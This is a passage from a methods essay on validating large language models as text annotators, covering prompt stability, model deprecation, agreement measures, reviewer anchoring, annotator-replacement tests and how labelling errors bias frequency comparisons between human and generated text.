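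*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) standardizes this kind of test. A separate program paraphrases the researcher's prompt, the annotator model labels the same texts with every version, and alpha across the versions is the stability score. When the paraphrasing program's temperature is low, it produces rewordings that a researcher might have written, but as the temperature rises they eventually become garbled. So only a fall in agreement at low temperatures suggests that the annotation is fragile.

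Barrie and colleagues applied the procedure to twelve political science tasks, again mainly with gpt-3.5-turbo. Most tasks were repeatable over 30 runs of a fixed prompt. With reworded prompts, agreement on seven of the twelve fell below 0.8 or varied widely, even at fairly low paraphrasing temperatures. When the model sorted survey answers by political issue, much of the disagreement came from replies in the wrong format, and agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed them. Removing such replies barely helped when the model had to guess a person's vote from a profile that left out party and ideology, because the profile contained too little evidence.

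One test of GPT-4o's stability used a single task, classifying passages from British party manifestos as left-wing or right-wing. GPT-4o was more stable than a small DeepSeek model across runs and across rewordings. This result may not hold for a long linguistic codebook, because a manifesto's politics may be easier to identify than a rhetorical move.

Checking stability costs little. The full set of about 3.1 million labels cost roughly $158 with gpt-3.5-turbo and would have cost about $800 with GPT-4o. For most datasets, 2% of the data was enough to show the basic trends.

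### Why consistent labels can still be wrong

An annotator model that labelled every question as a request would get a perfect alpha on repeated runs but mislabel every genuine question. In a less extreme case, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ran Google's Gemma 4 three times on political advertising and obtained F1 scores that were low but almost identical (0.513, 0.512 and 0.514).

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports that two runs of a Llama model on 1,000 texts agreed at an alpha of 0.99, while the models agreed much less with crowdsourced human labels. The researchers suspect that the human labels were noisy. They may be right, but the alpha of 0.99 is not evidence either way, because a model that misunderstood empathy in the same way each time would score just as high.

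Taking the majority label from several runs, as Reiss recommends, reduces only random error. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of labelling a sentence correctly, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is then correct 84% of the time. If each run's chance is 30%, the majority is correct only 16% of the time. Voting makes the labels more consistent in both cases, but less accurate in the second.

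*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends stability tests as a shortcut that needs no validation procedure. Unstable labels are a good reason to revise the prompt before paying people to check its output, but even stable labels still need that check.

The total count can also stay the same between two runs while individual labels change, for example if 40 sentences change from *request* to *no request* and another 40 change the other way. This may not matter if a researcher reports a single frequency, but it does if they break the count down by genre or generator. It is worth reporting both the agreement on individual sentences and the spread of the final counts.

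### Moving to a later model

Changing the model usually alters more labels than rerunning the same one. In *TRACES*, GPT-4o agreed with itself across runs at a kappa of 0.80, but with GPT-4o-mini at only 0.60. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show that the choice of model can even reverse a statistical conclusion.

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated labelling tasks over several months and found that most language models varied more between rounds than crowd workers did. The exception was a Llama model that the researchers ran themselves. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the study compared several different models with a single pool of workers. Several separately trained groups of people might have varied just as much.

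A model name does not always identify a fixed version. OpenAI regularly points the API name *chat-latest* to a new snapshot, so the same script can send sentences to a different model a month later. The name *gpt-4o* pointed to gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in a list that a developer posted in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum. If a paper reports only "GPT-4o", readers cannot tell which of several versions it used.

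Recording the snapshot solves that problem only while the snapshot exists. The table combines dates from OpenAI's announcement of 29 January 2026, its *Deprecations* and its November 2026 list of shutdowns.

| Version | Notice given | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (API) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
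| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 (API) | 14 October 2026 | due 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 (API) | 11 June 2026 | due 11 December 2026 |

Some business and university customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In April, OpenAI scheduled the first snapshot to shut down in October, and by November it no longer listed that snapshot among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months' notice for the last two GPT-4o snapshots.

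Newer pipelines have the same problem. Morin and Marttinen Larsson used GPT-5 for their study of *consider*, and that snapshot is due to be withdrawn a month before GPT-4o's. A fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model, so the GPT-4o parser that Matsuda and colleagues trained will stop working too. Nobody will be able to rebuild it through OpenAI's self-serve platform, which closes to new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

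### After the shutdown

How much a reader can still check depends on what the researchers saved. Anyone with the texts and the stored labels can recount the features and rerun the statistics. If they also have a human-labelled sample, they can recalculate sensitivity and specificity, or have new annotators label more sentences from the same texts. The raw replies show whether the script misread an answer, and the prompt shows which definitions the model received. If the researchers kept the labels from several runs, a reader can also calculate how closely those runs agreed.

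Without the model, nobody can test whether a new run or a reworded prompt would have given other labels, or extend the study with the same annotator. For example, a researcher might add texts from a 2027 generator to a comparison that GPT-4o labelled in 2025. If a different model labels only the new texts, any difference between old and new may come from the change of annotator, so the new model has to relabel the old texts as well. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement, and until 14 January researchers can still run both models on the same validation sample to see where their labels differ. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but most readers could not carry out a replication that depends on it.

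Open-weight models avoid the shutdown problem because researchers can download the model's numerical parameters and keep them. Running the model on their own machines also lets them control the batches. SGLang, the software that LMSYS describes, can do the additions in the same order whatever the batch size, so the same request gives the same output. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend open-weight models for this reason and say a suitable processor rents for $0.50 to $1.50 an hour. They find that models with 70 billion parameters or more are difficult and expensive to run locally and often do no better on a given task than smaller ones.

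Later researchers can repeat an open-weight model's runs, reword its prompt and apply it to new texts for as long as someone keeps a copy of the model. But it cannot show which labels GPT-4o would have given, and it may be less stable, as the small DeepSeek model was on the manifestos.

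## Checking the labels against human annotators

An annotator model's labels may be consistent but wrong, so researchers compare a sample of them with human labels. The result depends heavily on which agreement measure they report and on whether the human annotators had already seen the model's answers.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose a person and an annotator model both label the same 1,000 clauses for a linguistic feature. The person marks the feature in 50 clauses. The model marks it in 30 of those 50 and in 30 others.

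| | Person: feature | Person: no feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: feature** | 30 | 30 |
| **Model: no feature** | 20 | 920 |

Raw agreement is the share of items to which both gave the same label:

raw agreement = (30 + 920) ÷ 1,000 = 95%

This figure means little for a rare feature. A program that always answered "no feature" would also agree with the person on 950 of the 1,000 clauses, without finding a single case.

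Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The person marks 5% of the clauses and the model marks 6%. If each had placed those marks at random, they would agree on marking 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of the clauses and on leaving 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% unmarked. Chance agreement is therefore 89.6%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or about 0.52. The program that always answers "no feature" gets a kappa of 0.

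Krippendorff's alpha pools all the annotators' labels to estimate the agreement expected by chance, so it works with more than two annotators and when some have skipped items. Researchers also use it for repeated runs. In this example, it is also about 0.52.

Kappa and alpha treat the person and the model as equals, whereas precision and recall take the person's labels as correct. Here precision is 50% (30 of the model's 60 marks) and recall is 60% (30 of the 50 true cases). F1 combines the two:

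F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) ≈ 0.55

Raw agreement, kappa and F1 do not show whether the model marks too many clauses or too few. If the model marked 60 clauses and the person 50, swapping their labels would leave all three scores unchanged, so someone who wants to count a feature needs precision and recall separately.

Rare features also need large samples. A random sample of 100 clauses from this corpus would contain about five true cases, too few to estimate recall. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three people label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The coders' raw agreement in those four was above 85%, but alpha was below 0.45, and changing a single label could change alpha substantially.

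A high agreement coefficient between GPT-4o and human labels is also hard to judge without one between human annotators for comparison. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-4o-2024-05-13 to sort 10,536 messages from students' chat histories. On 100 messages from each of five broad categories, kappa between GPT-4o and human labels ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. But the two people who developed the codebook settled their disagreements by revising the definitions, and did not measure how often they agreed. The study's main finding, that students used ChatGPT more in the week after it had apologised to them, also depends on one of 42 narrower subcategories, and the kappa for a broad category does not show how accurate the labels inside it are.

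### Blind labelling and review

In blind labelling, people label the text without seeing the model's answer, and the researcher then compares their labels with the model's. In review, people see the model's answer and mark it right or wrong.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a careful version of blind labelling. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset, and the researchers revised the guidelines to answer their questions. Five of the ten then labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset without seeing anyone else's labels. The annotation cost $4,078.

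Having people review GPT-4o's labels takes less preparation. In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) asked people in India, Mexico and the United States to mark passages in English book reviews that they found hard to understand. GPT-4o then assigned each passage to a type, such as cultural or non-cultural, and grouped passages that concerned the same thing. Two experts, graduate students in linguistics and computer science, each marked 120 of GPT-4o's decisions right or wrong. Of the 54 items they both reviewed, they agreed on whether the type was right for 48 (89%) and on whether the grouping was right for 52 (96%). Saha and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o's annotations were reliable.

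The 89% is the agreement between the two experts, not GPT-4o's accuracy. At least one expert accepted the type in 51 of the 54 shared cases, or 94%. Since they disagreed on six, both accepted it in only 45, or 83%. A kappa calculated from these counts is about 0.45. At least one expert accepted each shared grouping decision, so kappa for the grouping is about zero despite the 96% agreement. This low kappa doesn't show that the groupings were bad, but since the experts never both rejected one, their agreement is no evidence that they would have recognised a bad one.

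#### What reviewers never see

A reviewer who sees only the passages that a model has marked cannot find the ones the model missed. In the example of 1,000 clauses, the reviewer would check the 60 marked clauses and find 30 of them right, a precision of 50%, but would never see the 20 missed clauses. A more cautious model that marked only the 30 true cases would score 100% in this review while still missing 40% of the instances of the feature.

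The reviewer could also read a sample of the unmarked clauses, but only 20 of those 940 contain the feature, so they would have to read about 47 clauses to find each omission. Blind labelling of a random sample requires just as much reading, but it yields both precision and recall from the same labels.

In the study by Saha and colleagues, participants had already marked the passages, so GPT-4o did not have to find them and the experts had a label to judge for every item. The experts' approval is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o could find such passages itself. Saha and colleagues tested that ability separately and called the results mixed.

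Reviewers who read the whole text can, in principle, notice omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians missed most of the errors, catching about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the others. Reviewing medical messages is very different from linguistic annotation, but the result suggests that people are no more likely to overlook omissions than other errors.

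#### How the model's answer changes the reviewer's

A second weakness of review is that people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that measured this effect. It used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and a codebook with 20 labels, such as *mistrust or skepticism*. Five crowd workers labelled each excerpt without help. Other groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

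Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its list, although GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons. The counts also differed between the two sets of human labels. For example, the unassisted majority found *basing decisions on data*, one reason for getting vaccinated, in four excerpts, while the assisted majority found it in 19.

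Some of the 15 additional labels may be right, because a suggestion can draw attention to something a hurried worker has overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues could not determine whether they were, since the task was subjective and the workers often disagreed even without help. But the assisted labels cannot be used to measure the model's accuracy, because the model influenced them. Trained linguists may be harder to influence than crowd workers, but the experiment did not test this.

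Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, with the same annotators in both conditions. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for the level of concern and the causes the writers blamed. They labelled one dataset alone, then corrected a language model's labels on another. In the second round they agreed with one another much more, and the distribution of their labels changed significantly. The model's labels did not shift in a similar way, so a difference between the two sets of comments is an unlikely explanation. Practice could explain some of the higher agreement, because the assisted round came second.

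High agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that the labels are right if the reviewers all saw the same suggested labels. Their judgments are then no longer independent, and their agreement partly measures how willing they are to accept the suggestions.

The effect is not always large. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a test in which two annotators judged a language model's emotion labels on 40 text fragments. Agreement between the annotators, and between them and the model, was 70% to 80%. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they had annotators review the model's labels for the next 160 fragments. Forty fragments are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Reviewing labels also does not reliably save time. The crowd workers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues were no faster with suggestions,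 though having to answer an extra question about the suggestions may have slowed them down.

Planting errors in annotations is a way to measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), reviewers revised earlier annotations of translation errors, to which the researchers had added false marks where no earlier annotator had seen an error. The median reviewer kept 8.8% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, but one reviewer kept 78.8%. Revision also increased agreement between separate groups of annotators. A linguist who has to rely on review could plant a few wrong labels in the same way to learn which reviewers to trust.

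Fast review can also be reserved for the cases that need it. *QuanReview* (2026) is a program that takes two sets of labels, made separately by people and a language model, and matches the passages that overlap. A reviewer then sees the conflicts one at a time and can accept either version, combine them, or send the passage back to be annotated again from the original text. The model's accuracy can still be measured against the first human labels, which it didn't influence, but not against the reviewer's final choices, because the reviewer has seen both answers.

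### When people disagree with one another

Blind labels are independent of the model but not always correct. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a manual check of 108 passages that human annotators had marked as errors in computer-generated text. Of these annotations, 49 were correct, 31 were wrong, 17 had the wrong category, and the rest were partly correct or undecidable. A model that disagreed with these annotators would often have been right.

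Accuracy can also depend on which person supplies the reference labels. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CALICO*, had two trained coders label messages that people had sent to AI companions. For the intimacy of what the user disclosed, the coders gave the same label to only 34.8% of the messages. The researchers then used each coder's labels to improve a prompt for GPT-5.4-mini, and tested both prompts on 35 new messages:

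| | Accuracy against coder A | Accuracy against coder B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt tuned on coder A** | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| **Prompt tuned on coder B** | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The model had learned coder A's reading of the codebook. If only coder A had labelled the validation sample, the first prompt would have looked fairly accurate, and the result would not have shown that another trained coder would reject most of the model's labels.

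Linguistic categories can be just as unsettled. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) applied Appraisal theory, a framework for describing how speakers express evaluations. Agreement was too low to treat either the human or the model labels as reliable training data, partly because the guidelines did not state whether annotators should label implicit evaluations as well as explicit ones.

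A gap like that is easier to overlook when a language model does the labelling. *What is a protest anyway?* (2026) points out that human annotators ask what counts as a protest, whereas a model returns plausible labels even when nobody has defined the term. The paper's simulations show that neither using a more accurate model nor correcting the estimates afterwards with human labels removes the resulting bias.

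Nakamura and colleagues tested how much a clearer codebook improves agreement among human coders. One of their 14 tasks was to decide whether a text concerned the domestic politics of an adversary. The first codebook, which they compiled from the published article, gave an alpha of about 0.27 among the three coders. They then wrote a version with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the same coders relabelled the same texts, alpha rose to about 0.64.

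Most of the recent language models also agreed more closely with the human annotators when given the more detailed instructions, and several reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the annotators. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with these instructions, so a codebook that helps people can be too complicated for a weak model. GPT-4o was not among the 13 models.

The improvement from 0.27 to 0.64 probably overstates how much a new codebook would help other coders. The three coders were the researchers, who had written the new rules and already seen the texts. The result also comes from a single task. Still, a different model could not have fixed the first set of labels, because there was no consistent human reading for it to match.

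The pattern was the same on the other tasks. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the seven harder tasks, the coders' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Human agreement varies so much between tasks that a fixed threshold, such as an F1 of 0.8, makes little sense. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) instead test whether the model agrees with a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three people, who all label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

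1. Leave out one person. For each item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the person left out.
2. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as that person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε (epsilon). The margin is there because human labels cost more, so a researcher may accept a slightly worse annotator that is much cheaper.
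4. Repeat this for every person, then correct for the number of tests, since each additional test is another chance of a false success. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for the fact that the tests share data.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of people against whom the model succeeded. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

For example, Ana labels one clause *no request*, while Ben, Carla and the model label it *request*. When Ana is left out, the model matches both Ben and Carla and Ana matches neither, so the model wins. When Ben is left out, he and the model each match Carla but not Ana, so they tie.

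Suppose that over 100 clauses, the model is closer than Ana to the other annotators on 6, Ana is closer on 10, and they tie on 84. The model did at least as well as Ana on 90% of the clauses, and Ana did at least as well as the model on 94%. With a margin of 0.10, the model's result is not significant (p ≈ 0.07). With a margin of 0.15, it is significant (p ≈ 0.004) and would remain so after the correction for three people. The same labels can pass or fail depending on the margin, so a report of the test has to include it. Ana was closer to the others more often than the model was, so the model can pass without being better than her.

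Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did consistently better than the open models, and examples in the prompt generally helped. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed, but that is a generous standard when there are up to 24 to choose from. The correction in the fourth step accounts for the number of human annotators but not for the number of prompts a researcher may have tried before finding one that passed.

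Rare features are a more serious problem for linguists. Imagine that 5 of 100 clauses contain the feature, that three people label all 100 correctly, and that the model labels every clause "no feature". Each person does better than the model on five clauses and ties with it on 95, a difference of 0.05. Because this is significantly smaller than a margin of 0.10 (p ≈ 0.01), the model counts as beating all three people, even after the correction, and would pass the basic test without ever finding the feature. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which is the better choice for counting a rare construction.

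### Replacing one person in a panel

In many projects, the annotators vary from item to item. Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, and some published datasets do not record who gave which label. The Alternative Annotator Test cannot handle such data because it has to leave out one annotator at a time. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the requirements of the existing tests.

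The AltRA-Test, developed by several of the same people as the earlier test, compares panels of annotators instead of individuals. It draws items at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and picks at least three human labels for each. It then forms a second panel by replacing one of the human labels, chosen at random, with the model's label. It calculates an agreement coefficient for both panels, usually Krippendorff's alpha, and repeats the whole draw many times to measure how much the difference varies. The model passes if the mixed panel is non-inferior, meaning that its agreement is not lower than the human panel's by more than a set margin. In practice, the mixed panel's coefficient plus the margin has to exceed the human panel's coefficient in at least about 95% of the draws.

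The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

This margin is the default for the panel size the researchers used to calibrate the test, and larger panels get a smaller one. If the human alpha is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel has to stay above 0.67. If the human alpha is 0.30, the margin is 0.07, so a model gets more leeway on tasks that people find hard.

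The test uses alpha, so the model that always answers "no feature" fails it. In the example with five true cases in 100, the three people agree perfectly, so their alpha is 1. Replacing one of the three labels on each item with the model's "no feature" lowers alpha to about 0.48.

About 100 items are often enough, according to simulations and trials on real datasets. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human coefficient is below 0.2, because there is then hardly any shared judgement for the model to preserve. The first codebook in Nakamura and colleagues' experiment had a coefficient of 0.27, so it would only just have qualified.

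Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Choosing the best method after seeing the results raises the second figure. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so passing on one feature doesn't reliably predict passing on another.

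Passing either test shows that a model can do the work of one typical annotator. But in many corpus studies, the model is the only annotator. One typical person would not be good enough to label a difficult feature alone, which is why projects collect several labels per item and take the majority. A model that passes may still be less accurate than the majority vote it replaces.

### The favourable case

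The broadest evidence in favour of language models comes from economics. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) present GABRIEL, a free program that sends texts to OpenAI's models with standard prompts and collects the ratings. They assembled more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper article is about sport, from about 300 public datasets with human labels. They did not select the datasets by how well a model did on them, so the collection is more informative than a handful of chosen examples.

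The best models agreed with the human label on 85% of the texts in the median task. In the middle half of the tasks, accuracy ranged from just over 70% to nearly 95%. At the tenth percentile it was around 50% or slightly more, hardly better than guessing at random between two equally common labels.

Asirvatham and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with individual people on 23 variables that several people had rated. They correlated the model's ratings with the human average, and each person's ratings with the average of the others. GPT-5 did better than the individuals on 13 variables, worse on 3 and about equally well on 7. They conclude that GPT is generally indistinguishable from human evaluators.

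Only two of the 23 variables in that comparison concern language. For the other 21, GPT-5 was given the name of a country and a year and rated the country's political institutions from general knowledge. When GPT-5 rated the politeness of online comments, its ratings had a correlation of about 0.55 with the human average, and it did better than individual raters. The correlation was higher for the formality of sentences, at 0.78, but there GPT-5 did slightly worse than individual raters. People evidently agree more closely about formality than about politeness, which is why GPT-5 could do better than individual raters on politeness despite the lower correlation.

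GPT-4o did worse than the newer models in these tests. Even GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, outperformed it on the labelling tasks. OpenAI funded the research and employed two of the three researchers while they worked on it, which is a reason to want others to replicate it, though the human labels came from public datasets that OpenAI did not create.

The results are compatible with the much lower pass rate on the AltRA-Test, because a median accuracy of 85% leaves many tasks on which the model does worse than a person, and Omar and colleagues included older and smaller models as well as images and sound. Together, the studies make it reasonable to expect a current model to label a clearly defined feature about as well as one person. However, results vary so much between tasks that the studies do not justify skipping the check for a particular feature.

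### What agreement with people cannot reveal

All these measures compare a model with people, so they cannot detect a mistake that both make. If human annotators overlooked the same everyday metaphors that the fine-tuned model of Fuoli and colleagues missed, the two would agree on them. The model could then pass both tests while undercounting the metaphors in the corpus.

Nakamura and colleagues found that models and people have trouble with the same texts. On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched a given coder on about 89% of the texts when the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% when those two were split. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the texts or the codebook, in which case neither side is wrong. But the same pattern would appear if the difficult texts had one correct label that people and models both often missed. Independent specialists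 labelled some texts from two of the studies, and they did not disagree with the coders noticeably more than the coders disagreed with each other. This makes gross errors by the coders less likely, but the specialists could have made the same mistakes.

A second language model is a poor substitute for such specialists. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 had an F1 of only 0.44 against unassisted human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models shared labeling tendencies that the people did not, so their agreement could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

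The tests also cannot detect a difference in accuracy between human and model text if the sample contains only one of them. Sadallah and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-5.5's labels with human labels only on human-written introductions. A pass on 100 human-written clauses is no evidence of accuracy on generated ones, which may use other constructions or express the same feature more explicitly. A mixed sample of 100 does not solve the problem, because good labels on one half can offset worse labels on the other.

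A researcher can run the test separately on about 100 items of human text and 100 of generated text. Passing both tests would not show that the error rates are equal, because each test tolerates some loss. The model could pass both by doing as well as a person on human text and falling just within the margin on generated text.

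## How labelling errors distort a comparison of human and model text

Even an annotator model that passes a test on both kinds of text still makes errors, and simple algebra shows how they change the frequencies that a researcher reports. Let p be the true share of sentences with a feature, Se the annotator's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. True cases make up p of the corpus, and the annotator finds a share Se of them. Non-cases make up 1 − p, and it wrongly marks a share 1 − Sp of those. The observed frequency q is the sum of the two:

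q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

In the invented example of 1,000 sentences, 10% were requests, sensitivity was 80% and specificity was 95%. The formula gives 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%, which matches the 125 sentences that the model labelled as requests.

The same annotator would undercount a common feature. If 40% of the sentences were requests, it would report 35%. At a true rate of 20%, missed requests and false positives cancel out, so the reported frequency is correct even though 8% of the labels are wrong.

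Because false positives and false negatives can cancel out, a more accurate annotator can produce a worse count. Suppose the true rate is 20% and sensitivity rises from 80% to 95% while specificity stays at 95%. Accuracy improves from 92% to 95%, but the reported frequency rises from the correct 20% to 23%. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that a method can classify most documents correctly but give badly biased proportions. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, added that the bias can grow even as accuracy rises.

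### When the error rates are equal

If the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity on human and model text, subtracting one observed frequency from the other gives:

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₂)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the measured difference between human and generated text is 0.85 times the true difference. A feature that occurs in 30% of human sentences and 20% of generated ones appears to occur in 30.5% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. The difference keeps its direction as long as the annotator does better than chance, but disappears if the annotator guesses at random.

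Labelling errors can shrink ratios much more than differences. In the teaching example *Misclassification Bias Illustration*, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, so a true difference of 60 points appears as 36 and a true ratio of 4 as about 2.1. The effect is worse for rare features. If 2% of generated sentences and 1% of human ones contain a construction, an annotator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports 6.7% and 5.9%. Most of the positive labels are false, and a construction that is twice as common in generated text seems only 1.15 times as common.

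According to CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias*, a ratio of frequencies stays unbiased when specificity is 100%, even if low sensitivity means the annotator misses many cases. Both frequencies are then too low by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

Error rates that are equal in the long run can still differ by chance in a single study. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) give an example from epidemiology in which a test detects, on average, 90% of the people exposed to a risk, whether or not they became ill. The true risk ratio is 2.00, and the estimated ratio is 1.83 if the test detects exactly 90% in both groups. If it happens to detect 92% of the exposed people who became ill and 87% of those who did not, the estimate is 2.04.

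### When the error rates differ

Differential error is labelling error whose rate differs between the groups compared. It can create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose 30% of sentences in both corpora contain the feature, but the annotator finds it more reliably in generated text, perhaps because the wording there is more explicit. The feature can then appear more common in generated text.

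| | Human text | Model text |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
| True cases found, as a share of all sentences | 27.0% | 29.4% |
| False cases, as a share of all sentences | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| **Observed frequency** | **30.5%** | **32.9%** |

With 10,000 sentences in each corpus, this false gap of 2.4 points is highly significant (p ≈ 0.0003), and a researcher would conclude that the generator overuses the feature. The overall accuracy of about 95% would not reveal the error. An annotator with 90% sensitivity on both corpora would have been less accurate overall, but it would have reported the same rate, 30.5%, for each.

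Adding text makes the false gap more likely to be statistically significant, because it reduces random variation but leaves the gap at 2.4 points. The gap would not be significant with 1,000 sentences per corpus, but it would be with about 2,900 or more.

Differential error can also reverse a difference. If the true frequency in the generated text were 29% instead of 30%, the annotator's labels would give 32.0% for the generated text and 30.5% for the human text, a significant difference in the wrong direction.

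For rare features, differences in specificity matter more than differences in sensitivity. When the true frequency p is the same in both corpora, the false gap is:

false gap = p × (difference in sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (difference in false positive rate)

If a feature's true frequency is 5% in both human and model text, a difference of 8 points in sensitivity creates a false gap of only 0.4 points, but a difference of 3 points in the false positive rate creates one of almost 3 points. In medical screening, too, unequal false positive rates cause most of the bias when two proportions are compared, according to *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*.

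A validation sample of 100 sentences per corpus is too small to reveal such differences. If a feature occurs in 30% of sentences, each sample contains about 30 true cases, and the annotator in the table would find about 27 of them in human text and 29 in model text. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in sensitivity, a researcher would need roughly 140 true cases per corpus, which requires labelling more than 450 sentences in each.

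Fang and colleagues list poorer performance on particular linguistic styles as one source of systematic error, and warn that high accuracy and agreement do not rule out such error. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated its consequences for a study of a new antibiotic. Three artificial annotators decided whether each of 10,000 patient records mentioned a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0, expressed as a logistic regression coefficient, which measures how strongly belonging to one group raises the odds of the label.

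| Accuracy | Errors | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 85.0% | Flips 15% of labels at random | 0.62 |
| 93.6% | Misses 25% of true cases among treated patients, 1% among the others | 0.37 |
| 93.8% | Misses 3% of true cases among treated patients, 30% among the others | 1.43 |

In the simulation, the least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. Yang and Wang chose differences in sensitivity of 24 and 27 points to make the contrast clear, so the simulation does not show how often this happens with real annotators.

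### Distances between whole distributions

Some studies compare the shares of all the categories at once, such as statements, questions and requests, and summarise the difference as a single distance. The same errors affect this distance, because each observed share includes both the sentences correctly labelled as that category and those the annotator wrongly put there.

Suppose the human and model corpora have the same true distribution of labels, but the annotator mislabels 20% of requests as questions in human text and only 5% in model text.

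| | Statements | Questions | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares, both corpora | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Observed in human text | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Observed in model text | 60% | 21% | 19% |

Total variation distance, a common measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It should be 0 here, but the labels give 3 percentage points. Equal errors on both corpora would have left it at 0. Such errors can only shrink a real distance or leave it unchanged.

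A distance cannot be negative, so when the true distributions match, every false gap adds to the total, even if the gaps run in opposite directions. A reader who sees only the distance also cannot tell that the 3 points come entirely from confusing requests with questions, but could suspect it from the separate shares. In a ranking of generators by distance from human text, a generator can move up or down only because the annotator labels its text more or less accurately.

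### How often the errors change a conclusion

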